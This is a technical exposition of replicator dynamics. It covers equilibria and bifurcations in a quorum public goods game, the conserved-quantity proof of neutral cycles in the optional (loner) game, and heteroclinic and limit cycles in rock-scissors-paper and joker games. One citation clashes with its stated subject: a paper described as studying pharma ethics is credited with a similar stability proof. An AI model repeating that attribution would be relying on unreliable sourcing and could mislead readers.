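| Cooperator | – | −2.47 | −0.40 |
| Defector | −0.53 | – | −0.93 |
| Protector | +0.40 | 3.01ω − 2.07 | – |

A population of protectors is never stable. Without defectors there is no risk, so ordinary cooperators can invade because they avoid the extra cost of protection and lose nothing. If protection is effective enough (ω > 0.688), defectors can invade as well.

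A population of cooperators is stable because a lone defector saves 0.54 by not contributing but raises the risk of failure from zero to 75%, an expected loss of 3.01.

A population of defectors is stable too, and ω does not appear in its invasion rates because a single protector cannot form a quorum. Li and colleagues show that this state is stable if

c(1 − r/N) > L(1 − ρ)ρ^(N−1)

The right-hand side is small in this example because, with four defecting co-players, contributing lowers the risk of failure only from 99.9% to 99.6%. The loss L would have to be about 194, instead of 4, for a rare cooperator to spread.

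### From two stable outcomes to three

The next step is to look for mixtures on the sides. The side between cooperators and defectors has one, at 54% cooperators. It is a saddle, so without protectors the population ends up cooperating if more than 54% cooperate at the start, and defecting if fewer do. The side between cooperators and protectors has no mixture, because protectors always earn 0.4 less than cooperators.

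The side with defectors and protectors is where a new stable state can appear. At ω = 0.2, for example, defectors earn more than protectors unless at least about 70% of the population protects. As ω rises, protectors gain most where they are likely to complete a quorum. Their payoff catches up with the defectors' at ω = 0.525, when protectors make up 27% of the population. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, and above it there are two new mixtures:

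| Effectiveness ω | Protectors in the unstable mixture | Protectors in the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 50% |

At ω = 0.7, the stable mixture has eigenvalues of −0.53 along the side and −0.42 for rare cooperators. It persists because extra defectors raise the risk and make protection more valuable, while extra protectors make each one less likely to be needed.

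The population now has three stable states: all cooperators, all defectors, and a mixture of defectors and protectors. At ω = 0.7, their average payoffs are 1.30, −4.00 and −1.42, respectively. The mixture has a much higher average payoff than universal defection, but ordinary cooperators who enter it cannot spread, because they earn 0.42 less than the players already there.

The outcome depends on the population's starting point. In a population of defectors and protectors with ω = 0.7, protection survives only if at least 12% protect at the start. At ω = 0.9, Li and colleagues followed the population from 45,451 starting states spread evenly over the triangle. All reached one of the three stable outcomes except the all-protector corner, which is itself an equilibrium. Starting states with too many defectors ended in universal defection. Better protection can therefore keep an established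 system going, but it cannot help a few protectors spread among defectors.

An earlier bifurcation, at ω = 0.288, creates two equilibria inside the triangle, at 30% cooperators, 43% defectors and 27% protectors. One is a saddle and the other is unstable in every direction, so the population gains no new stable outcome. However, the saddle changes the boundary between the starting points that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection.

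### How the threshold depends on the parameters

A larger quorum requires more effective protection:

| Quorum T | Lowest ω for a stable mixture | Protectors at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.661 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.832 | 95% |

With a quorum of three or four, a mixture of defectors and protectors exists below the threshold, but ordinary cooperators can invade it. The mixture becomes stable at the threshold, where the cooperators' invasion rate turns negative. Leaving cooperators out of the stability test would therefore give a threshold that is too low.

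For a quorum of two, the threshold rises almost linearly with the extra cost κ. It is lowest at ρ ≈ 0.54, where one defector causes failure 46% of the time. If ρ is much smaller, groups with several defectors are almost certain to fail, so lowering ρ further has little effect.

A larger loss can split the range of ω that allows a stable mixture. At L = 6, Li and colleagues find a stable mixture for ω between about 0.3175 and 0.3225, none just above 0.3225, and one again from 0.5925 upwards.

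### What a numerical search can miss

The range at L = 6 is so narrow that a search could easily miss the stable mixture. Li and colleagues tested values of ω at intervals of 0.0025, and only three fell in that range. With intervals of 0.01, they would have found the mixture at one value at most.

A common way to find mixtures on a side is to compute the payoff difference at many points and look for changes of sign. This method fails at a saddle-node bifurcation, where the difference touches zero without changing sign. Just above the bifurcation, both mixtures can lie between neighbouring points, so the method misses them. Setting both the payoff difference and its slope to zero locates the bifurcation directly. This gives two equations for two unknowns, the share z and the threshold value of ω. For bifurcations inside the triangle, the conditions are A = 0, B = 0 and a determinant of zero.

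On a side of the triangle, the payoff difference is a polynomial in one share, so standard software can compute all its roots at once. Li and colleagues did this for their maps of the parameter ranges. Inside the triangle, they started a root-finding program from each point of a 13 × 13 grid that lay in the triangle and removed duplicate solutions. They state that the solutions found depend on the grid and the tolerances and may not include every equilibrium. Repeating the search with a finer grid is an easy way to check for missed equilibria, and bounds derived by hand can rule out whole parameter ranges. For example, no interior equilibrium can exist below ω = 0.24, because protectors always earn less than cooperators there.

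Another check is to count the saturated equilibria, which are those that no absent strategy can invade. A game normally has an odd number of them. *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity* (2026) confirms this in 10,000 random pairwise games with ten strategies, by examining all 1,023 possible combinations of strategies in each game.

The number of saturated equilibria must be odd because each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices of the saturated ones add up to 1. *Proof of the Feldman-Karlin Conjecture on the Maximum Number of Equilibria* (2009) describes how the same argument lowers the maximum number of equilibria in a genetic model from 2^(n−1) to 2^(n−1) − 1. With three strategies, saddles have index −1 and all other equilibria have index +1 if no eigenvalue is zero.

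In the quorum game at ω = 0.7, there are seven saturated equilibria:

- Four have index +1: all cooperators, all defectors, the stable mixture of defectors and protectors, and an unstable equilibrium inside the triangle with 56% protectors.
- Three have index −1: the saddle between cooperators and defectors, the saddle between defectors and protectors, and a saddle inside the triangle with 6% protectors.

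The indices add up to 1, as they should. Missing one equilibrium inside the triangle would have made the total 0 or 2. Allahverdyan, Babajanyan and Hu (2019), in *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment*, use this kind of count for the replicator equation. If the equilibria on the sides and corners stay as they are, a new stable mixture inside the triangle must come with a saddle, so finding one without the other means the search is incomplete.

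The index count cannot detect a missing pair of equilibria with opposite indices, because the indices cancel. Saddle-node bifurcations create such pairs, so it is still necessary to solve for the bifurcations directly even when the total is correct. The count also fails if an equilibrium has a zero eigenvalue, as the all-loner corner does in the loner game.

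## Proving that a population cycles: the game with an option to abstain

In the loner game, neither the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium nor the invasion rates at the corners determine whether a disturbed population spirals back to the equilibrium, spirals away from it or keeps circling it.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) proved in *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* that the population cycles. They found a quantity that stays constant as the strategies' shares change, and the curves on which it is constant are closed loops. Nonlinear replicator equations can rarely be solved this completely, but this one can, because a change of variables separates the effect of the loners from that of the cooperators.

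### Changing variables

Since the three shares sum to one, two variables are enough to describe the population. The proof uses the share of loners, z, and the cooperators' share among participants, f = x/(x + y). As before, the contribution c is 1.

The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/y, equals f/(1 − f). Under the replicator equation this ratio grows at the relative rate P_C − P_D, which is −F(z), where F is the defectors' advantage from the payoff calculation. The relative growth rate of f/(1 − f) is f′/[f(1 − f)], so

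f′ = −f(1 − f)F(z)

For the loners, z′ = z(σ − P_avg). Putting x = f(1 − z) into the earlier formula for the population average gives

z′ = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))[σ − (r − 1)f]

In the state with 20% cooperators, 30% defectors and 50% loners, f is 0.4 and F is −0.0375. The equations give f′ = 0.009 and z′ = 0.047, and this value of z′ matches the one from the full list of groups.

Whether f rises or falls now depends only on z, and whether z rises or falls depends only on f. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, f changes direction at z = 46.1%, and z changes direction at f = 50%. When loners make up less than 46.1% of the population, defectors earn more than cooperators, so f falls. Once fewer than half of the participants cooperate, loners earn more than the average participant, so z rises. Above 46.1% loners, cooperators earn more than defectors, so f rises again. Once more than half of the participants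 cooperate, the average participant earns more than a loner, so z falls and the cycle repeats.

This sequence shows that the population rotates around the mixture, but not whether the rounds grow, shrink or stay the same size.

### The threshold at r = 2

A mixture of all three strategies requires F(z) = 0 for some z between 0 and 1. Fellner, Latos and Suzuki (2018), in *Large-time asymptotics of a public goods game model with diffusion*, find out when this happens by dividing F by 1 − z:

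F(z)/(1 − z) = b_0 + b_1 z + … + b_(N−2) z^(N−2), with b_k = 1 − r(k + 1)/N

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.2z − 0.8z² − 1.4z³. The coefficients always decrease from one to the next, so their sign changes at most once. By Descartes' rule of signs, the polynomial has at most one positive root.

At z = 0 the polynomial equals 1 − r/N, which is positive. At z = 1 it equals (N − 1)(2 − r)/2. If r is above 2, the value at z = 1 is negative, so the polynomial has exactly one root ẑ between 0 and 1. If r is 2 or less, that value is positive or zero and the polynomial has no root below 1, so defectors earn more than cooperators however many people stay out.

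The threshold is 2 because the smallest group that can play is a pair, where contributing raises a player's own payoff only if r is above 2.

At the mixture, z′ must also be zero, so f = σ/(r − 1). This lies between 0 and 1 because σ is below r − 1. The equilibrium shares are therefore

loners: ẑ

cooperators: (1 − ẑ)σ/(r − 1)

defectors: (1 − ẑ)[1 − σ/(r − 1)]

In the worked example, they give the mixture found earlier, with 46.1% loners and 26.9% each of cooperators and defectors.

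### Rescaling time to find a conserved quantity

Both rates of change contain factors that are positive everywhere inside the triangle. Dividing both rates by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) changes how fast the population moves along its path, but not the path or the direction of travel. If s is time on the new clock, then

df/ds = −v(z), where v(z) = F(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]

dz/ds = u(f), where u(f) = [σ − (r − 1)f]/[f(1 − f)]

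Each rate now depends only on the other variable. Let U(f) be a function whose slope is u(f), let V(z) be one whose slope is v(z), and define H = U(f) + V(z). As the population moves, H changes at the rate

dH/ds = u(f) × df/ds + v(z) × dz/ds = −u(f)v(z) + v(z)u(f) = 0

So H is constant along every path. Physicists call such a system Hamiltonian. One example is a frictionless pendulum, where H is the energy and stays constant as the pendulum keeps swinging.

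The first part of H is

U(f) = σ ln f + (r − 1 − σ) ln(1 − f)

The second part has the form

V(z) = (1 − r/N) ln z + (r/2 − 1) ln(1 − z) + R(z)

where R(z) stays finite for all z from 0 to 1. The two logarithms describe what happens near the ends. Near z = 0, F is close to 1 − r/N, so v behaves like (1 − r/N)/z. Near z = 1, both F and 1 − z^(N−1) shrink in proportion to 1 − z, and v behaves like −(r/2 − 1)/(1 − z).

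For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, we can write out the whole function:

H = ln f + ln(1 − f) + 0.4 ln z + 0.5 ln(1 − z) − 0.3 ln[(1 + z)(1 + z²)] + 0.6 arctan z

Anyone who simulates this game can use H to check the program. If H drifts during a run of the replicator equation, the time steps are too large, and any inward or outward spiral may be an artefact.

### Why the curves are closed

U(f) rises until f reaches σ/(r − 1), then falls. It tends to minus infinity as f approaches 0 or 1, because both its coefficients are positive. For r between 2 and N, V(z) likewise rises while F is positive, falls once z passes ẑ, and tends to minus infinity at both ends. H therefore has a single peak, at the mixed equilibrium, and tends to minus infinity towards every edge of the (f, z) square.

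For any value of H below its peak, z must lie within some range around ẑ. Each z inside this range allows exactly two values of f, one on each side of σ/(r − 1), and they merge into one at the ends of the range. As z varies, the two values trace two curves that join into a single closed loop around the equilibrium. No point on the loop is an equilibrium, so the population goes all the way round and returns to its starting state. Every path inside the triangle, apart from the equilibrium itself, is therefore a closed orbit.

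*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which studies ethics in pharma medicine, completes a similar proof with a conserved quantity that has one peak and falls to minus infinity at each edge. That quantity is also concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere in each variable. Fellner and colleagues show that V in the loner game is concave if r is above both 2 and N/3, but not always when N is large and r is close to 2. The orbits are closed either way, since the argument needs only a single peak.

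Concavity does matter in an extension of the game in which f and z vary from place to place and spread by diffusion. Fellner and colleagues prove that, if H has the right curvature, the differences between places die out and the whole population settles on one of the closed orbits.

### The cycles in numbers

The linearised equations give the period of small oscillations. Close to the equilibrium of the worked example, f rises at a rate of 0.247 times the amount by which z exceeds its equilibrium value, and z falls at a rate of 0.474 times the amount by which f exceeds its own. Both therefore oscillate with period 2π/√(0.247 × 0.474), or about 18.4 units of time. With proportional imitation at α = 1/2.8, one cycle takes about 51 revisions per person.

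For larger cycles, we can calculate the extremes of each share directly from H. The share of loners, z, is highest and lowest when f, the share of participants who cooperate, is 50%, and f is highest and lowest when z is 46.1%. For example, the state with 20% cooperators, 30% defectors and 50% loners has H = −1.961, compared with −1.917 at the equilibrium. Starting from that state, z moves between 32% and 61%, and f moves between 40% and 60%.

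The table lists this orbit and two larger ones, with periods found by numerical integration. Each orbit passes through a state with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, where the share of loners is at the minimum given in that orbit's row.

| Range of loners | Range of cooperators among participants | Period | Average share of loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 46% | Close to 50% | 18.4 | 46% |
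| 32% to 61% | 40% to 60% | 19.1 | 47% |
| 10% to 85% | 21% to 79% | 27 | 53% |
| 1% to 98% | 7% to 93% | 83 | 78% |

Large cycles are slow because they pass close to the all-loner corner, where both invasion rates are zero. On the largest orbit in the table, almost nobody takes part most of the time, except during short waves of cooperation followed by defection.

### When r is 2 or less

For r up to 2, F is positive at every z below 1, so f, the fraction of participants who cooperate, always falls. If f starts above σ/(r − 1), the share of loners shrinks until f drops below that value. The loners' share then rises towards 100%.

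A similar argument works backwards in time. As we go back, f rises, and once it exceeds σ/(r − 1), the share of loners rises too. Every path inside the triangle is therefore a homoclinic orbit, meaning that it leaves the all-loner state and returns to it.

H is still constant along these paths. However, the coefficient r/2 − 1 is negative when r is below 2, so V rises to plus infinity at z = 1 instead of falling. The curves of constant H then run into the all-loner state instead of closing around an equilibrium.

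We can also use H to calculate the size of a burst of cooperation. With N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, if 1% of the population takes part and 99% of these participants cooperate, participation climbs to 53% before it collapses. If 80% of them cooperate, it peaks at only 1.8%.

### Long-run averages

Closed orbits make some averages easy to calculate, because every quantity returns to its starting value after one period. Dividing the equation for z by z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) leaves σ − (r − 1)f on the right. The left side is then the rate of change of a function of z, so it averages to zero over a cycle. The average of f over any cycle is therefore σ/(r − 1), its equilibrium value.

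Dividing by z(1 − z^(N−1)) instead shows that the average share of cooperators, divided by the average share of all participants, also equals σ/(r − 1).

The average share of loners does depend on the size of the cycle, as the table shows. Hauert and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this. In their 2002 article on volunteering, they state that the average shares equal the equilibrium shares. That is a standard result for two-player games with linear payoffs, but it doesn't hold for this game. The table agrees with their 2001 report, in which they describe numerical calculations where the average moves towards the all-loner corner as the orbit grows.

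The logarithm of each strategy's share changes at the rate P_i − P_avg. This rate averages to zero over a full cycle, so all three strategies have the same average payoff. Loners always earn σ, so cooperators and defectors also average σ, and the option to play the public goods game adds nothing to the population's average income. Hauert and colleagues conclude that in the long run nobody does better or worse than the loners.

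This conclusion holds for a strategy's payoff averaged over time, but the number of people using each strategy changes over time. Cooperators are relatively common when participants do well, and defectors are relatively common when participants do badly. On the orbit where loners range from 10% to 85%, weighting each moment by the number of people using the strategy gives cooperators an average payoff of 1.10 and defectors 0.90. The average over the whole population is still 1.

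### What r, σ and N change

The formula f = σ/(r − 1) has a surprising consequence: a more productive public good lowers the cooperators' share among participants. People join as long as the average participant earns more than σ. With a higher r, fewer cooperators are enough to keep participation attractive, and defectors fill the remaining places. The equilibrium for N = 5 and σ = 1 changes as follows:

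| r | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 29% |

Hauert (2003) points out in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that raising r first increases the cooperators' share of the whole population and then reduces it. In this example the share peaks at about 27%, near r = 3.3. The later decline is small, and most of the people a higher r draws into the game become defectors.

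At r = N the cycles disappear. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when there are no loners, so every point on the edge between them is an equilibrium, and the population can drift along the edge. Whenever loners are present, cooperators earn more than defectors. If the population drifts to where loners can invade, it comes back to the edge with more cooperators than before. Hauert and colleagues find that drift and occasional loners eventually bring the population close to full cooperation.

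Raising the loner's payoff σ doesn't change the equilibrium share of loners, because F doesn't contain σ. It changes only the proportions of cooperators and defectors. With r = 3, the equilibrium has 13% cooperators and 40% defectors when σ = 0.5, and 40% cooperators and 13% defectors when σ = 1.5. When loners earn more, participants must also earn more to stay in the game, which requires more cooperation among them.

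Raising N has the opposite effect. It leaves the mix of cooperators and defectors among participants unchanged but increases the share of loners. With r = 3 and σ = 1, the equilibrium has 29% loners when N is 4, 46% when N is 5 and 76% when N is 10. The number of people per group who play changes much less, from 2.8 to 2.7 to 2.4, and approaches about 2.15 for very large N. Cooperators earn as much as defectors only if few people in each group play, so inviting more people mainly increases the number who decline.

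### If a lone participant plays alone

The proof so far relies on the rule that a lone participant gets the loner's payoff. This rule is still in use, for example in García and Traulsen's (2025) description of the optional game in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. But it is a convention, and Hauert's online simulation has separate settings for the payoffs of a lone cooperator and a lone defector.

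Suppose instead that a lone participant still plays the game, like a farmer who builds a flood barrier and benefits from it even if no neighbour helps. A lone cooperator then earns r − 1 and a lone defector earns nothing, as in the earlier comparison of rules.

The defectors' advantage is still the average of 1 − r/S over the possible group sizes S, but now the average includes S = 1. The earlier formula for the mean of 1/S gives

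F_1(z) = 1 − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

The population average becomes simpler too. Every participant gives up σ, and every cooperator adds r − 1, whether or not there are partners. So P_avg = σ + (1 − z)[(r − 1)f − σ], and the equations are

f′ = −f(1 − f)F_1(z)

z′ = z(1 − z)[σ − (r − 1)f]

Since (1 − z^N)/(1 − z) equals 1 + z + … + z^(N−1), F_1 falls steadily as z rises, from 1 − r/N at z = 0 to 1 − r at z = 1. When r is between 1 and N, the first value is positive and the second is negative, so F_1 has exactly one root between z = 0 and z = 1.

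The rest of the proof goes through almost unchanged. Dividing both equations by f(1 − f)z(1 − z) again makes each rate depend only on the other variable. U(f) is the same as before, and the second part of the conserved quantity is now

V_1(z) = (1 − r/N) ln z + (r − 1) ln(1 − z) + a finite remainder

Both coefficients are positive for any r between 1 and N. If σ lies between 0 and r − 1, the conserved quantity again has one peak and falls to minus infinity at every edge, so all orbits are closed. There is no longer a threshold at r = 2. That threshold came from the rule that a game needs at least two players, not from optional participation itself.

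In the worked example, having lone participants play alone changes the results only slightly. The equilibrium moves from 46% to 41% loners, and the period of small oscillations falls from 18.4 to 14.5 units of time. But with r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, everyone ends up as a loner under the usual rule, whereas the population cycles around a mixture of 70% loners, 19% cooperators and 11% defectors if lone participants play alone.

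*Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) adapts the proof of Hauert and colleagues to competing types of tumour cell. Its equations are the two above in different notation. The benefit from a tumour's blood supply replaces r, and the benefit from acidity, divided by the group size, replaces σ.

A third rule destroys the cycles. If a lone participant earns nothing, whether cooperator or defector, F is the same as under the usual rule, but the equation for the loners becomes

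z′ = z(1 − z)[σ − (r − 1)f(1 − z^(N−1))]

With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, there is still a mixture with 46% loners, but it is now unstable, and small disturbances double about every 14 units of time. Dividing both rates by the same factor as in the original proof gives a flow that expands everywhere, so by Dulac's criterion, a standard test, no closed orbits remain. Almost every population ends up with everyone staying out. Each of the three rules reasonably describes some situation, so a modeller who wants to predict cycles has to decide what happens to people who find no partners.

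### A degenerate system

Other small changes to the game can remove the closed orbits. In *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024) let each person who stays out add an amount β to what the participants share. With N = 5 and r = 3, they find closed orbits at β = 0 but a stable mixture when σ = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

Even a tiny β has this effect. It adds the term −βz/(1 − z) inside the square brackets of the original equation for z. This term slows the growth of the loners' share more when that share is high. In the worked example with β = 0.01, oscillations around the mixture halve in about 170 units of time, or nine cycles. If each loner instead took 0.01 away from the participants, oscillations would grow at about the same rate.

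The result also depends on whom people imitate. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) divide the population into two subpopulations whose members all play together but copy only members of their own subpopulation. Depending on the initial composition of the two subpopulations, the population either settles at a mixture or moves outwards towards the edge of the triangle. Closed orbits remain only for initial compositions on the boundary between these two outcomes, which includes the case where both subpopulations start with the same composition.

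Changing the copying rule can change the stability of the mixture without changing its position. Hauert and colleagues find that with copy-if-better, closed orbits still surround the mixture in the worked example, but for other parameter values the mixture attracts or repels the population. With best reply, the mixture is stable and the oscillations die down. Mutation also generally destroys the conserved quantity.

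Hauert and colleagues warned in their 2001 report that the dynamics are "highly degenerate". They listed five features that a typical system would not have: an equilibrium surrounded by closed orbits, a conserved quantity, a chain of equilibria joined along the boundary, an equilibrium with zero eigenvalues, and an even number of Nash equilibria. For r between 2 and N, the two Nash equilibria are the mixture and the all-loner state.

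## Telling neutral cycles, limit cycles and heteroclinic cycles apart

The closed orbits of the loner game are neutral cycles, which small changes to a model usually destroy. Other games have more robust cycles. With a stable limit cycle, populations that start from different states end up repeating the same sequence of strategy shares. Near an attracting heteroclinic cycle, a population moves closer to the edge of the triangle with each cycle and spends longer each time with almost everyone using the same strategy.

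A graph of a few rounds can look similar in all three cases, but the long-run predictions differ:

| | Neutral cycle | Stable limit cycle | Attracting heteroclinic cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the swings | Depends on the starting state | Same from all nearby starts | Grows towards the edge |
| Time per round | Constant for each orbit | Constant | Longer every round |
| After a small disturbance | A slightly different orbit | Back to the same cycle | Outwards again |
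| Average shares over time | Constant for each orbit | Constant | Never settle |

A quick check is to simulate one population that starts near the mixed equilibrium and another that starts near the edge. If their swings become equally large, the model probably has a limit cycle. The names used in papers are less reliable. For example, Bousseyroux and colleagues call the outward spiral in their loner game a "heteroclinic limit cycle", although the population approaches the edge rather than an isolated closed orbit.

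### Rock-scissors-paper with a win worth g

The simplest game for comparing these outcomes is rock-scissors-paper played in pairs, where the payoff is g for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its only mixed equilibrium has a third of the population using each strategy. Huang, Chen and Lin (2022) state in *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* that this mixture is stable for g above 1, neutral at g = 1 and unstable for g below 1.

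We can prove this with the product of the three shares. The logarithm of each share changes at the rate P_i − P_avg. The three payoffs add up to g − 1, and the population average is (g − 1)(xy + yz + zx). The logarithm of the product xyz therefore changes at the rate

(g − 1)[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)] = [(g − 1)/2] × [(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²]

The sum of squares is positive everywhere except at the equal mixture. If g is above 1, the product keeps rising until the population reaches the equal mixture, where the product is largest. If g is below 1, the product falls towards zero, so the population approaches the edge. If g = 1, the product is constant and every orbit is closed.

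| g | Small disturbances | Period near the mixture | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Halve every 4.2 units of time | 7.3 | Equal mixture |
| 1 | Stay the same size | 10.9 | Neutral cycles |
| 0.5 | Double every 8.3 units of time | 14.5 | Heteroclinic cycle |

Neutral cycles occur only when g is exactly 1, so *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) lists only the mixture and the heteroclinic cycle as robust outcomes for the one-population game.

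Suppose g is 0.5 and almost everyone plays rock. Paper then grows at rate 0.5 while scissors shrinks at rate 1. Once paper has taken over, scissors grows back at rate 0.5, so its recovery takes twice as long as its decline. Each stay near a corner therefore lasts about twice as long as the one before. If one stay lasts 10 units of time, the strategy that ends it starts from a share of about 0.7%. The third stay after that lasts 80 units, and the strategy that ends it starts from a share of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

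### The product test

At each corner of a rock-scissors-paper cycle, one rare strategy grows and the other shrinks. The corner's expansion rate is the rate of growth, and its contraction rate is the rate of shrinking, written as a positive number. The invasion-rate test gives both. In a less symmetric game, these rates can differ between corners.

The heteroclinic cycle attracts nearby populations if the product of the three contraction rates is greater than the product of the three expansion rates, and repels them if it is smaller. If a win has payoff g and a loss has payoff −1, the contraction product is 1 and the expansion product is g³.

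Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, explains the test through the time the population spends near each corner. The ratio of each stay's length to that of the previous stay approaches the contraction rate at the corner just left divided by the expansion rate at the new corner. Over a full round, stays therefore lengthen by a factor of the product of the contraction rates divided by the product of the expansion rates. If the expansion rates are all 1 and the contraction rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 6, this factor is 1.5, so the cycle attracts even though expansion is faster than contraction at two of the three corners.

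Topaz applies the test to a population of people who defend democratic institutions, people who disrupt them, and a public that tolerates disruption but penalises those who confront it. Without the public, defenders would win against disruptors. But if the cycle attracts, disruptors keep returning to dominance and stay dominant longer each time. The time-averaged share of disruptors never settles either, because each new period of dominance is long enough to change it.

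In the loner game, both invasion rates at the all-loner corner are zero, so the test is inconclusive. It works for the version in which a lone participant plays alone. With c = 1, the contraction rates are r − 1 − σ at the all-cooperator corner, 1 − r/N at the all-defector corner and σ at the all-loner corner. The expansion rates are the same three numbers in a different order, so the two products are equal for all r, N and σ, as they should be if the orbits are closed.

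### Why three strategies are not enough in pairwise games

Rock-scissors-paper between pairs has no limit cycle (an isolated closed orbit) for any g. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits Zeeman (1980) with the general result that no three-strategy game with a pairwise payoff matrix has one.

Topaz outlines a proof that tracks two ratios of shares, such as y/x and z/x. After a change of time scale, these ratios obey the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for two interacting species. When these equations have a single mixed equilibrium, multiplying both rates by a suitable positive factor gives a flow that expands area everywhere, contracts it everywhere or preserves it everywhere. By Dulac's criterion, no closed orbit can exist in the first two cases. In the third, any closed orbits are neutral.

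With four strategies there are three ratios, so this two-dimensional argument no longer applies. Pairwise games can then have limit cycles. Duong and Han note that simulations with four or more strategies have also produced chaos.

For pairwise rock-scissors-paper games, Topaz shows that the inequality that makes the edge attract is also the one that makes the mixture repel. There is no range of payoffs where both attract or both repel. Nonlinear group payoffs, mutation and some kinds of noise add terms that break this link. If there is only one mixed equilibrium and no path inside the triangle ends at a corner or on a side, the possible combinations are:

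| Mixture | Edge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Repels | Repels | There is a stable limit cycle |
| Attracts | Attracts | There is an unstable limit cycle |
| Repels | Attracts | No limit cycle is needed, but there may be some |
| Attracts | Repels | No limit cycle is needed, but there may be some |

The first two rows follow from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. In two dimensions, a path that stays in a bounded region can approach only an equilibrium, a closed orbit or a closed chain of equilibria joined by paths. If the mixture and the edge both repel, the path must approach a closed orbit. If both attract, the same argument applies with time reversed.

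### A group game with a limit cycle

Griffin and Wu (2023) add three-player meetings to rock-scissors-paper in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*. In pairs, a win gives w and a loss gives −1. In their main example, a rock that meets two scissors gets 2w, while two rocks that meet one scissors get w/4 each. A rock loses 1 if it meets two papers and 1/2 if it meets one paper and another rock. If all three strategies meet, each player gets 0. A player's expected payoff is its average payoff from pairs plus its average payoff from groups of three.

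Near a corner, the strategy that beats the residents grows at rate w + 2w = 3w, while the one that loses to them shrinks at rate 1 + 1 = 2. By the product test, the edge attracts if w is below 2/3 (about 0.667). By Griffin and Wu's eigenvalues, the equal mixture attracts if w is above 4/6.5 (about 0.615). The edge and the mixture both attract when w is between these values, so there must be an unstable limit cycle.

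Griffin and Wu found this cycle numerically at w ≈ 0.625. Populations that start inside it spiral in to the equal mixture, and those that start outside it spiral out to the edge, so no population would stay on the cycle for long. In the game without groups of three, both thresholds are at w = 1, so there is no range of w with a limit cycle.

The difference comes from how players share a win. If two rocks that meet one scissors earned w/2 each instead of w/4, the two thresholds would be equal again.

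### The joker game

A stable limit cycle appears in a public goods game by Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*. Their third strategy is the joker, who contributes nothing, receives nothing and damages the public good. Each joker in a group takes d from the participants, who share the loss equally. With c = 1, k cooperators and j jokers in a group of N, the payoffs are

defector: (rk − dj)/(N − j)

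cooperator: (rk − dj)/(N − j) − 1

joker: 0

For N = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, the corner test gives these results in an infinite population:

| Everyone is a | Everyone earns | Rate for cooperators | Rate for defectors | Rate for jokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | – | +0.4 | −2 |
| Defector | 0 | −0.4 | – | 0 |
| Joker | 0 | +0.4 | −1.6 | – |

A lone cooperator among jokers earns r − 1 − (N − 1)d, since it gets back its whole multiplied contribution but also suffers all the damage. Cooperators can therefore invade if

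r > 1 + (N − 1)d

In the example, r must be above 2.6. If d were above 0.5 instead, jokers and cooperators could not invade each other. Defectors would still invade cooperators and jokers would still replace defectors, so the population would end up all jokers.

Jokers gain by making others worse off. In a population of M, a single joker among defectors earns 0 while the defectors lose d/(M − 1) on average. This gives the joker a small advantage, which disappears as M grows because most defectors never meet the joker. In the infinite population, one eigenvalue at the defectors' corner is therefore zero, although Arenas and colleagues call all three corners saddles.

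Jokers still spread among defectors once there are enough of them to matter. Without cooperators, their share grows as

z′ = dz²(1 − z^(N−1))

In the example, jokers take about 225 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%.

If d is zero, jokers have no advantage over defectors at any share, and the cycle disappears. Arenas and colleagues find that the population then stops at a mixture of defectors and jokers with no cooperators.

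### Why the joker game has no limit cycle without mutation

The joker game is closely related to the version of the loner game in which a lone participant plays alone. Let f again be the share of participants who cooperate, and let F_1(z) be the defectors' advantage in that version. The joker equations are

f′ = −f(1 − f)F_1(z)

z′ = z(1 − z)[d(z + z² + … + z^(N−1)) − (r − 1)f]

The only change is that d(z + z² + … + z^(N−1)), which increases with the share of jokers, replaces the loner's payoff σ. As jokers become more common, they harm the participants more and their relative advantage grows, and this feedback pushes the population outwards.

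At the mixed equilibrium of the example, 8% of the population are cooperators, 51% are defectors and 41% are jokers. Small disturbances circle it about once every 24 units of time and double in size every 5.6 units.

An unstable mixture could still have a limit cycle around it. We can rule this out by dividing both rates by f(1 − f)z(1 − z), as in the loner proof. The new rate for f doesn't depend on f, and the new rate for z increases with z, so the rescaled flow expands everywhere. By Dulac's criterion, there are then no closed orbits. Every population that starts with all three types, except at the mixture itself, spirals out to the heteroclinic cycle.

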